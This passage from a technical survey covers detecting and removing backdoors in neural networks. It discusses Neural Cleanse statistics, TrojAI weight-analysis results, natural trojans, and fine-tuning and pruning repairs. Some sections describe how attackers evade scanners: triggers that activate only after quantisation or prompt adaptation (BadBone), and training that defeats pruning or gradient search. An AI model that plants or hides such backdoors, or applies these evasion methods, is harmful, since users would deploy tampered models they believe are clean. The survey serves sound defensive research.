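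The defender now has one mask size per class. Suppose that a ten-class model gives sizes of 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108 and 20. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixel positions, so most of these patterns cover about a tenth of the picture. To judge whether the last class is unusual, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.5.
2. Take each size's distance from the median. The distances run from 0.5 to 8.5 for the first nine classes, and the last one is 79.5.
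3. Find the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD. Here it is 4.0.
4. Multiply it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The result is about 5.9.
5. Divide the distance of the smallest mask by this figure.

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\,s_{\min} - \operatorname{median}(s)\,|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}} = \frac{79.5}{5.9} \approx 13$$

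The usual threshold is 2, so the defender flags the last class. Using an ordinary standard deviation would have made that class stand out less, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. The ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 24.4, so the suspicious class is only 2.95 standard deviations from the mean.

If clean sizes follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes will fall more than two deviations below the median by chance, giving them an index above 2. If the sizes were also independent, about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one class below this cut-off. Because these rates apply only to clean classes and models, they do not give the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor. The statistics therefore do not support the common reading, given in *BELT* (2023), that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely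 to have a backdoor. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that a threshold of 2 sometimes produces very high false positive rates.

A different threshold can help. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) searches separately for each pair of source and target classes, which means 90 searches on CIFAR-10, and flags a pair when its score exceeds 7. This caught every backdoored pair under most of the attacks tested. It failed against WaNet, which warps the whole image, because the recovered patterns were small for both backdoored and clean pairs, so size didn't distinguish them. It also had trouble with a version of BadNets in which every class has its own target.

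When every class is a target, comparing classes reveals little because the median itself becomes small. The search can also miss a small pattern that exists. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum and miss the simple patch backdoors it was designed to find. Reese and colleagues describe an attack, GRASP, that deliberately causes this kind of failure by changing how the network responds around the trigger, so that gradient steps no longer lead to it.

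Newer methods also search for triggers other than patches. UNICORN, from a TrojAI team, optimises a transformation of the input along with the mask and pattern, so it can search for triggers in an image's frequencies or style. Against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the triggers it recovered worked 95.6% of the time on average. The method is useful for reconstructing a trigger, but finding one that works does not prove that someone tampered with the model.

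### Reading the weights

A defender with enough example models can avoid the search. They collect networks known to be clean or backdoored, describe each with a list of numbers, and train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. These numbers can be as simple as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer. Many teams add the largest singular values of each weight matrix, which summarise its structure. To judge a new model, the defender then runs the classifier once.

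A backdoor can leave an easily measured trace in the last layer. For each class, this layer multiplies the network's features by a row of weights and adds up the results. In many networks the features are never negative, so positive weights never lower the score. If the backdoor's target class is "bird", that row must score highest for real birds and also for trucks, cats and ships carrying the trigger, whose features vary widely. A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego found that the target row therefore tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights.

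The method adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range. Suppose nine row sums range from 1.0 to 2.0 and the tenth is 5.0. The gap is 3.0 and the range of all ten is 4.0, so $Q$ is 0.75, well above the usual cut-off of about 0.47 for ten values. The test needs no example models, but they help to set a better threshold because row sums vary more in some architectures than in others.

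Comparing individual weights across models is harder because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in different orders, so weights at the same position may not correspond. Another TrojAI team fed raw weights to a logistic regression and tried sorting them by value first. They measured the results by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

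Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers, all trained from random starting weights. For street-scene ResNets trained from a pretrained model, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Networks that start from the same weights keep their neurons in roughly the same order, so sorting throws away useful information. With such networks, the defender can instead subtract the pretrained model's weights and examine what changed.

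Weight analysis requires a large and varied collection of example models, and an attacker who knows the method can adjust the weights to avoid detection. A positive result is only a probability that the model has a backdoor, and it doesn't include a trigger that the defender could test.

### What the TrojAI tests found

Over the programme, the test teams built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each round of the competition, the teams published some models for training and withheld others. Competitors sent their detectors as sealed software packages to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran them on the hidden models without internet access. This prevented competitors from inspecting the test models to learn about the triggers. In many rounds, NIST also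 kept a separate holdout set to check whether competitors had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

The first main metric was cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model probability $p$ of having a backdoor, the penalty is $-\ln p$ when the model is backdoored and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it is clean. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, but the penalty for a single confident mistake can be far larger. In August 2020 a detector from Indiana University reached an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but had a cross-entropy of 6.19. Teams spent so much time adjusting their probabilities that the programme switched to AUC. That made the rankings fairer, but a buyer with one suspicious model also needs a threshold, which AUC does not provide.

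In the first four rounds, all on image classification, the best inversion methods had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.93. The next table shows later rounds for which Reese and colleagues report scores for both approaches. Each cell gives the highest AUC in the relevant chapter.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Three language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
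| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Object detectors find and label several things in one picture. The August 2022 round used two architectures and a single dataset, while the February 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures. Between the two rounds, the score for logistic regression on raw weights fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The score for the best inversion method fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

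Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. In one experiment with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection from weight statistics became less accurate with larger networks. A large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes that are indistinguishable from normal variation, whereas a small one needs large changes. Larger models also produce more features, so a classifier trained on those features needs more example models. The programme released fewer training models over time, from 1,000 in June 2020 to 12 for the first round on large language models in April 2024.

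Inversion suffers less from this because it tests behaviour, and the trigger still has to work however thinly the backdoor is spread across the weights. Size is only part of the explanation. The two object-detection rounds suggest that variety among the models also matters, and weight statistics still reached an AUC of 0.95 in a 2023 round on question answering. Some of the best scores in the inversion chapter also come from methods that do not search for a trigger. For example, the detector that scored 1.00 on game-playing agents measured how strongly small changes in the input affected each agent's decisions.

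Inversion takes much more computation. In the August 2022 round, each scan had to finish within 10 minutes, but Neural Cleanse and similar methods needed 50 hours on average because they had to search every combination of object, target class and position. ODSCAN, an inversion method that Purdue University's team built for object detectors, gradually narrows the search and finishes in a few hundred seconds. For ordinary classifiers, another Purdue method, K-Arm, cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast. It still returns to the other classes now and then, because the true target's mask is not always among the smallest at first. In one TrojAI model, that mask remained larger than many others until the fifth round of optimisation.

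Detectors that scored well on one set of models often did not do so on another. The test teams ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds involved image classification, yet a detector that did well in the third round did poorly on models from the second and fourth. One group of teams gradually improved, and its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's. Detectors built for images needed substantial redesign to work on text or other kinds of data. Some detectors did carry over, such as the one for game-playing agents, which had an AUC of 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without any adjustment.

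Part of the problem was overfitting. Several fourth-round detectors did very well on the public training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so competitors do not seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions. The scores fairly measure performance on models built in the same way as the training models, but a company that scans a model from an unknown source cannot be sure it was built that way.

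### Natural trojans

A network can develop a usable trigger without an attacker. If most training pictures of cows show grass, the network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental weaknesses natural trojans. In one CIFAR-10 example from *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern that looked like an aeroplane and caused the network to output "airplane".

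False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI. The test teams tried to reduce them by training accurate models that resisted adversarial examples, but competitors still had to filter out triggers that nobody had planted. In object detection, patches can fool naturally trained models more than half of the time. The patterns that ODSCAN recovered from backdoored models often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time, so success rate alone could not distinguish backdoored models from naturally trained ones. ODSCAN therefore also compares the model's confidence in individual detections.

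Ex-Ray, also from the Purdue team, tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a scanner has found a pattern that makes a network classify trucks as birds. Using clean pictures of both, the defender finds the smallest set of neurons in a late layer for which swapping activations between the classes makes the network classify trucks as birds and birds as trucks. The defender then finds the corresponding set for trucks with and without the pattern. If the two sets largely overlap, the pattern works through features that distinguish real birds from trucks, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural.

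Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons before searching for a trigger, by 17% to 41%. It might miss a backdoor if the attacker chose a trigger made of the target class's own features, such as a small picture of a bird when the target class is a bird.

Whether somebody planted the trigger matters more to some defenders than to others. An operator who wants a safe system has reason to fix the weakness either way, since an attacker could exploit a natural trojan too. A buyer who wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage needs stronger evidence that the trigger was planted.

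### Backdoors that wait for a change to the model

Scanning also assumes that the scanned model behaves like the deployed one. A conditional backdoor breaks this assumption because it stays inactive, even when the trigger is present, until someone compresses or adapts the model.

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits so that a network fits on a phone. This rounding changes every weight slightly, and an attacker can train the network so that the trigger has no effect at full precision but activates the backdoor after rounding. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), Neural Cleanse passed the full-precision models as clean whenever its results were stable. It flagged the quantised versions of four combinations of network and dataset, with an index above 2, but the patterns it recovered mostly didn't resemble the real trigger.

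Attackers can exploit other kinds of compression in the same way, including pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* reports results in 36 settings for attacks that compression activates. Neural Cleanse's AUC was lower than for ordinary backdoors in every setting and exceeded 0.7 in only seven. Even where its AUC was relatively high, Neural Cleanse did not identify the attacker's target class. A defender can scan the compressed model that will run, but a supplier cannot do this for every form of compression a customer might choose.

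*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that works only after the victim adapts the model. The attack targets visual prompt learning, a way to reuse a large pretrained network, or backbone, with little compute. The user leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to place around every image. With the right border, a network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 images. The attacker publishes a backbone whose backdoor needs both a learned border and the trigger, a white 10 × 10 square on a 224 × 224 image. The victim can train their own border, which the attacker never sees.

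The attack succeeded 98.7% of the time with a ResNet-50 backbone adapted to CIFAR-10. On the original ImageNet task, without a border, the square had no measurable effect. The CIFAR-10 attack succeeded 0.10% of the time on that task, the same rate as for a clean backbone. The victim might even prefer the tampered model, because it reached 91.0% clean accuracy after adaptation, compared with 51.6% for the clean backbone. It did better because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. Its ImageNet accuracy was about four percentage points lower than the clean backbone's.

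Yang and colleagues tested six published defences on models adapted to CIFAR-10, using three backbones and two versions of the attack. One version made the model assign every triggered image to a single class, and the other made it assign each triggered image to the class after its correct class.

| Defence | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Index between 1.03 and 1.45, so all six models passed as clean |
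| ABS | Detection | All six models passed as clean |
| MNTD | Detection | Flagged both models with a BiT backbone and missed most of the ResNets |
| NAD | Removal | Success rate on the ResNet-50 stayed at about 99% |
| CLP | Removal | Stopped the attack, but clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1% |
| D-BR | Removal | Did not remove the backdoor, and clean accuracy fell to 13.9% |

MNTD detects backdoors using classifiers trained on example models, in this case 200 clean and 200 backdoored ones. Yang and colleagues do not report its results on clean BiT models, so it may tend to flag BiT models whether or not they have a backdoor.

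Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor lying dormant, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* repeats this explanation. But dormancy cannot fully explain why the three detectors failed, because they were run on the adapted models, with the learned border in place and only the trigger missing. Neural Cleanse is designed to search for such a trigger. It probably missed the version of the backdoor that shifts every image to the next class because all ten classes are targets, so none stands out. It is unclear why it also missed the version with a single target. Scanning a model after adaptation is still sensible, but it was not enough here.

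The attacker needs to know roughly what the victim will use the model for, and the victim has to match the old classes to the new ones in the way the supplier recommends. When Yang and colleagues prepared a backbone with photographs of faces and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but accuracy on clean images was only 11.5%, which any user would notice. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack outside the laboratory.

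### From a verdict to a repair

When trigger inversion flags a model, it gives the defender a suspected target class and an approximate trigger, both of which help with removal. The defender can retrain the network on images stamped with the approximate trigger but labelled correctly, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes for Neural Cleanse. How well this works against the real trigger depends on the quality of the reconstruction. Weight analysis can flag a model but doesn't reconstruct a trigger, so the defender has to run an inversion as well or choose a removal method that doesn't need the trigger.

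A negative scan does not prove that a model is clean. With Neural Cleanse, an index below 2 means that the search found no class with an unusually small pattern in the tested version of the model. The model may still have a backdoor that uses a trigger other than a small fixed patch, affects all classes equally, or works only after compression or adaptation. The scores of clean and backdoored models can also overlap. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a clean CIFAR-10 model had a highest index of 1.32, while two backdoored models had 0.81 and 1.65, so no threshold could have separated the clean model from both of them.

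## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning, pruning and unlearning

The simplest way to repair a suspect model is to fine-tune it, which means training it a little longer on clean data. The defender does not have to scan the model or know the trigger first. But backdoors often survive fine-tuning, and most of the methods below try to make it more thorough.

### Why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning

Suppose that one unit in the last hidden layer of the BadNets model from the running example responds to the square. Let $a$ be its activation and $u$ the weight that connects it to the score for "bird". With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for this weight is

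$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (p_{\text{bird}} - y_{\text{bird}})\, a$$

where $p_{\text{bird}}$ is the probability that the network gives to "bird", and $y_{\text{bird}}$ is 1 if the label is "bird" and 0 otherwise. For a clean truck, $p_{\text{bird}}$ might be 0.01 and $a$ might be 0.02, so the gradient is 0.0002. If the defender could stamp the square on the truck and still label it "truck", $p_{\text{bird}}$ might be 0.99 and $a$ might be 5. The gradient would then be 4.95, about 25,000 times larger. Many networks use units that output exactly zero when their input is negative. A clean image that leaves such a unit at zero provides no gradient at all for the weights on either side of it.

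Real backdoors are less neatly separated from the rest of the network, so fine-tuning does have some effect. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set. Fine-tuning ran for ten passes through these images, with a learning rate (the size of each training step) that started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten after every two passes. The average success rate of six attacks dropped from 99.0% to 37.4%, with one attack at 9.2% and another at 75.1% after fine-tuning.

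Some of this improvement may come from data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips and partly masks the training images. Li and colleagues suggest that the black edges left by random cropping resemble the black-and-white BadNets trigger. If so, the augmented images act a little like correctly labelled images stamped with the trigger. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, contributes very little, because at their settings it would reduce $u$ by less than 1% over the whole run.

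The learning rate is the main choice in fine-tuning. Large steps disturb the backdoor but also reduce accuracy on clean images, and a small clean set may not be enough to restore it. The defender can measure this drop. Steps that are too small leave the backdoor intact without reducing clean accuracy, so a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't tell that the repair has failed. With pruning and unlearning too, the defender can usually detect a repair that is too strong but not one that is too weak.

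### Pruning units that clean images do not use

If clean images cannot change the dormant units, the defender can delete them. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Run clean validation images through the network and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the least active unit, measure clean accuracy, and repeat.
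3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as four percentage points.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean data.

Pruning first removes units that are inactive on all images, which changes nothing. It then removes units that respond to the trigger but not to clean images, and attack success falls. After that, it removes units needed to classify clean images, and accuracy falls too. In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, attack success dropped sharply only after they had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units. A defender cannot observe that drop, so the rule is to keep pruning until accuracy falls.

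Pruning alone, with a limit of 4%, lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector. Liu and colleagues describe all three pruned networks as immune, but that overstates the result for the traffic-sign detector.

"Fine-Pruning" describes an attack against pruning, in which the attacker trains the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same units. The defender can then no longer delete the backdoor without deleting useful units. But because clean images now activate the units that carry the backdoor, fine-tuning on those images produces gradients that can change them. Fine-pruning therefore combines pruning with fine-tuning. In the best case, it reduced attack success to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%.

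Fine-pruning did worse in later tests. With the same 5% clean set, Li and colleagues found that it left an average attack success rate of 67.0%, worse than fine-tuning alone. They suspect that their small network had so few units in its last convolutional layer that clean and backdoor functions were mixed. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) found that a BadNets backdoor kept a success rate of 100% after fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. However, they set the pruning ratio to 20%, far below the 68% that Liu and colleagues needed, so their test may understate what the method can do.

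Fine-tuning after pruning can bring a backdoor back. In another experiment, Iwahana and colleagues pruned the units that seemed to respond most to the trigger. On the traffic signs, this cut the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 0.3%, but fine-tuning the pruned network on clean data raised it to 98.8%. Perhaps the earlier layers still detected the trigger, and training rebuilt a connection from them to the target class. The effect depends on the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning after pruning lowered the average success rate from 16.8% to 0.2%. A defender who measures the success rate only after pruning could therefore miss a backdoor that fine-tuning has restored.

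### Learning from a fine-tuned teacher

In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean set, freezes it, and uses it as a teacher to repair the original model. The original, called the student, trains on the same images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the picture each group of layers is most active.

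To compute a map, the defender squares the activations at each position and adds them up over all channels, the separate feature detectors in a layer. If two channels have activations of 1 and 3 at one position, the value there is 10. If they have 2 and 2 at another, the value is 8. Plain addition would have given 4 in both places, so squaring emphasises strong activations. With $A_T^l$ and $A_S^l$ for the teacher's and student's maps after layer group $l$, the loss on an image is

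$$L\big(f_S(x), y\big) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A_T^l}{\|A_T^l\|_2} - \frac{A_S^l}{\|A_S^l\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Dividing each map by its length means that only its shape matters. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how closely the student must follow the teacher.

The table gives the percentage attack success rates that Li and colleagues measured after each repair. Trojan uses a patch, SIG adds faint stripes, and Refool adds what looks like a reflection. The Refool network classified traffic signs, and the others classified CIFAR-10 images.

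| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.2 | 99.7 | 4.8 |
| Trojan | 71.8 | 41.0 | 19.6 |
| Blended | 36.6 | 93.6 | 4.0 |
| Clean-label | 75.1 | 29.9 | 9.2 |
| SIG | 9.2 | 74.3 | 2.5 |
| Refool | 14.4 | 63.5 | 3.2 |
| Average | 37.4 | 67.0 | 7.2 |

Surprisingly, the student ends up with less of the backdoor than its teacher, which is itself a fine-tuned model that retains part of it. This may be because the attention term still provides a gradient for images the student already classifies correctly, so the middle layers keep changing after the ordinary loss has become small.

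Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, but a defender does not know which attack they face. If $\beta$ is close to zero, NAD becomes ordinary fine-tuning, and the defender could not detect the mistake from clean accuracy. Average clean accuracy was 80.6% after fine-tuning and 80.8% after NAD, although the attack success rate was more than five times as high after fine-tuning. With a larger clean set of 20%, NAD brought the success rate close to zero.

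### Perturbing the network or its inputs

Another way to get a useful gradient from clean images is to disturb the network until they cause errors. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, disturbs the weights. In a backdoored network, a small change to the units that serve the backdoor can be enough to send clean images to the target class. ANP looks for the most harmful change of this kind and gives every unit a mask value between 0 and 1 that limits the damage:

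$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; \alpha L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the $n$ units, and each unit has its own entry in $m$, $\delta$ and $\xi$. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second keeps it accurate under the worst perturbation. The defender works in rounds:

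1. Find the changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ that raise the loss on clean images the most. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a mask of 1, each unit's weights can vary between 70% and 130% of their original values.
2. Adjust the masks to lower the combined loss, and return to the first step.
3. After the last round, delete every unit whose mask is below a threshold and keep the others at full strength.

The pruning threshold is hard to choose. Iwahana and colleagues used 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on traffic signs and 0.001 on Tiny-ImageNet in their comparison. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, ANP reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 2.7% but left that of Trojan at 100%. With a larger ResNet-50, clean accuracy after a BadNets attack fell to 15.4%, an obvious sign of too much pruning. Tuning ANP for each network might give better results, but the defender would have only clean accuracy as a guide.

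FT-SAM also disturbs the weights, but it retrains the network instead of deleting units. It fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

In each step of basic SAM, the defender computes the gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$ and moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss, to $\theta + \rho\, g/\|g\|_2$. They then compute a second gradient there and use it to update $\theta$. This takes about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, but the clean images produce a larger loss, which pushes the weights more strongly away from the original solution. $\rho$ has to be large enough to disturb the backdoor and small enough to keep training stable.

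I-BAU changes the images and leaves the weights alone during the search. It looks for a universal perturbation, a single pattern $\delta$ that causes as many errors as possible when added to every clean image, and trains the network to resist it:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The defender alternates between finding a pattern and training against it. The search does not aim at a particular class, so nobody has to identify the target first. The best pattern $\delta^*$ depends on the weights, which adds a second term to the gradient:

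$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{\partial \delta^*}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. I-BAU also estimates the second, called the implicit hypergradient, which accounts for how the pattern would shift as the network changes. The second term would be zero if the search for the pattern reached an exact maximum inside the bound, but in practice the search stops earlier.

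A defender using I-BAU must choose the bound $C$, the learning rate and the number of rounds. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, gave I-BAU 5,000 images, half of the CIFAR-10 test set, and found that the best learning rate was 0.001 with the SGD optimiser and 0.0001 with Adam. One round removes most ordinary backdoors that send every class to one target. After many rounds against a difficult attack, the patterns began to resemble objects from the training classes, and accuracy fell. A defender can watch for this resemblance, which means that I-BAU has started to unlearn features the network needs.

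Iwahana and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same set-up, with a clean set of 5% and a poisoning rate of 10%. The next table gives each method's clean accuracy, then its attack success rate, both as percentages averaged over six attacks. Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), a 2023 method, also trains the network against perturbed images. The last row shows their own method, which the next part explains.

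| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 / 99.7 | 92.2 / 99.5 | 94.2 / 99.0 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5 / 19.6 | 91.4 / 13.6 | 94.8 / 65.4 |
| ANP | 89.9 / 49.3 | 33.8 / 25.0 | 84.2 / 59.4 |
| FT-SAM | 92.9 / 2.0 | 90.3 / 6.5 | 94.6 / 34.1 |
| SAU | 90.0 / 1.1 | 88.2 / 2.6 | 92.9 / 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 92.2 / 2.4 | 89.4 / 1.7 | 93.9 / 2.4 |

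FT-SAM has the best balance in the first column, but on traffic signs it left the attack success rate at 100% for BadNets and 60.8% for Blended. Clean accuracy on the traffic signs rose slightly after FT-SAM, so the repair would have looked perfect to a defender who measured only clean accuracy.

### Repairs that need the target class first

A defender can apply fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, ANP, FT-SAM and I-BAU to any suspect model without a detection result. Other methods, including the repair step in Neural Cleanse, first identify the attacker's target class. Two newer methods have built-in detectors.

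Iwahana and colleagues start from trigger-activated changes, the differences between a network's activations on a triggered image and on the same image without the trigger. A defender who knew these changes could train the network to ignore them, but computing them requires the trigger. The method therefore estimates them in the last hidden layer, where the rest of the network is just one linear step. For each class $k$, it finds the shortest vector $s_k$ that, when added to the features $\hat{x}_i$ of every clean image, moves them all into class $k$:

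$$\min_{s_k} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|s_k\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (w_k - w_j)^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_k) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector of final-layer weights for class $k$. With 2,500 images and nine rival classes there are 22,500 conditions, but only the image that is hardest to move matters for each rival, so nine conditions remain. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum, whereas Neural Cleanse can get stuck in a local minimum.

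For example, suppose there are two features and one rival class $j$, and $w_k - w_j$ is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the hardest image scores 10 lower for class $k$ than for class $j$, the shortest vector that closes the gap is $(1.2, 1.6)$, with length 10/5 = 2. If backdoor training has pulled the class boundary closer and reduced the gap to 4, the length is 0.8.

The defender compares the lengths across classes, as in Neural Cleanse, and flags a class whose length is far enough below the mean. Iwahana and colleagues set the threshold at 2 standard deviations for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and at 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet. With these thresholds, the method identified the correct class under all six attacks on each dataset. The threshold has to depend on the number of classes. With ten classes, no value can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of 3.5 would never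 flag anything. With the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the lowest class in a clean model was 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, so a threshold of 2 would have caused a false alarm. The main results include only one clean model per dataset, which is too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

For the repair, the defender fine-tunes for 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.01. The loss has one term for the clean images and another, with weight $\beta$, for the same images after the target's vector $s_p$ has shifted their features:

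$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta\, L\big(\mathrm{softmax}(W^\top(\hat{x}_i + s_p) + b),\, y_i\big) \Big]$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the final layer. The second term simulates correctly labeled triggered images, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

Raising $\beta$ lowers both attack success and clean accuracy. Iwahana and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on traffic signs and 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. They chose 2.0 for traffic signs because smaller values left some of the backdoors working. They could tell this only because they had the triggers.

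The size of the clean set also affected the results. On CIFAR-10, a 1% set gave an average attack success rate of 1.0% and a clean accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 2.4% and 92.2% for a 5% set. On traffic signs, a 1% set still removed the backdoors, but clean accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 70.2%. More clean data did not always remove a backdoor more thoroughly. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets success rate rose from 3.5% with a 1% set to 10.9% with 5% and 14.2% with 10%.

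The method can still work without identifying the target class. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped the detector and used the vector of a randomly chosen class at each training step, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 2.4% to 4.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 90.6%. The randomly chosen class is sometimes the real target, which seems to be enough for most attacks. Random choice did worse against input-aware triggers on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack success rate was still 20.2%.

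### Repairing a model with a small adapter

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) both to find the backdoor's target and to remove the backdoor. LoRA is a way to fine-tune a network by training few parameters. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. For a 512 × 512 matrix, which has 262,144 weights, a rank-8 adapter has 8 × (512 + 512) = 8,192 parameters.

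To find the target class, the defender trains one adapter per class to make the network favour that class. If a backdoor already leads to a class, the network should need only a small correction in a direction that its weights $W$ already support. The defender therefore measures the correction's size relative to $W$ and its cosine with $W$, converts both to scores of how unusual each class is, and subtracts the size score from the cosine score. The class with the highest result is the suspected target. The defender runs this search once with clean images and once with artificial images generated from the model. If both searches give the same class, only that class needs repair. Otherwise the defender works with a short list of candidates.

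The defender then reconstructs a trigger for the suspect class, as Neural Cleanse does. If the trigger is compact, the defender stamps it on clean images, keeps their true labels, and trains only an adapter. If it is spread over the whole image, the defender assumes the reconstruction has failed and fine-tunes briefly on clean data instead.

Arazzi and Nocera tested BadNets, Blended and WaNet attacks on four datasets and four network types, and every repair used a clean set of 5%. The table gives the results in per cent for the models whose target class the method had identified correctly. NAD and I-BAU ran on only two of the four network types.

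| Repair | Mean attack success | Median attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3 | 5.6 | 54.6 |
| NAD | 12.7 | 9.8 | 64.5 |
| LoRA adapter | 19.9 | 9.7 | 78.2 |
| ANP | 32.2 | 9.3 | 76.9 |
| Fine-pruning | 32.6 | 12.8 | 72.6 |

The attack success rate averaged 19.9% after repair. It ended near zero for most models, but stayed at 92% for WaNet on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and at 74% for BadNets on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet. The average excludes cases in which the defender would have repaired the wrong class.

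The comparison is uneven, partly because NAD and I-BAU were tested on fewer networks. The selection of versions may also have differed. For the adapter, ANP and fine-pruning, Arazzi and Nocera kept the version with the lowest attack success among those that lost at most five points of clean accuracy. They do not list NAD and I-BAU under this rule, which may explain part of those two methods' heavy accuracy losses, since NAD lost only 2.7 points in its own paper. The rule also requires measuring attack success, apparently with the real trigger. A defender who had to choose a version without this measurement could get a worse result.

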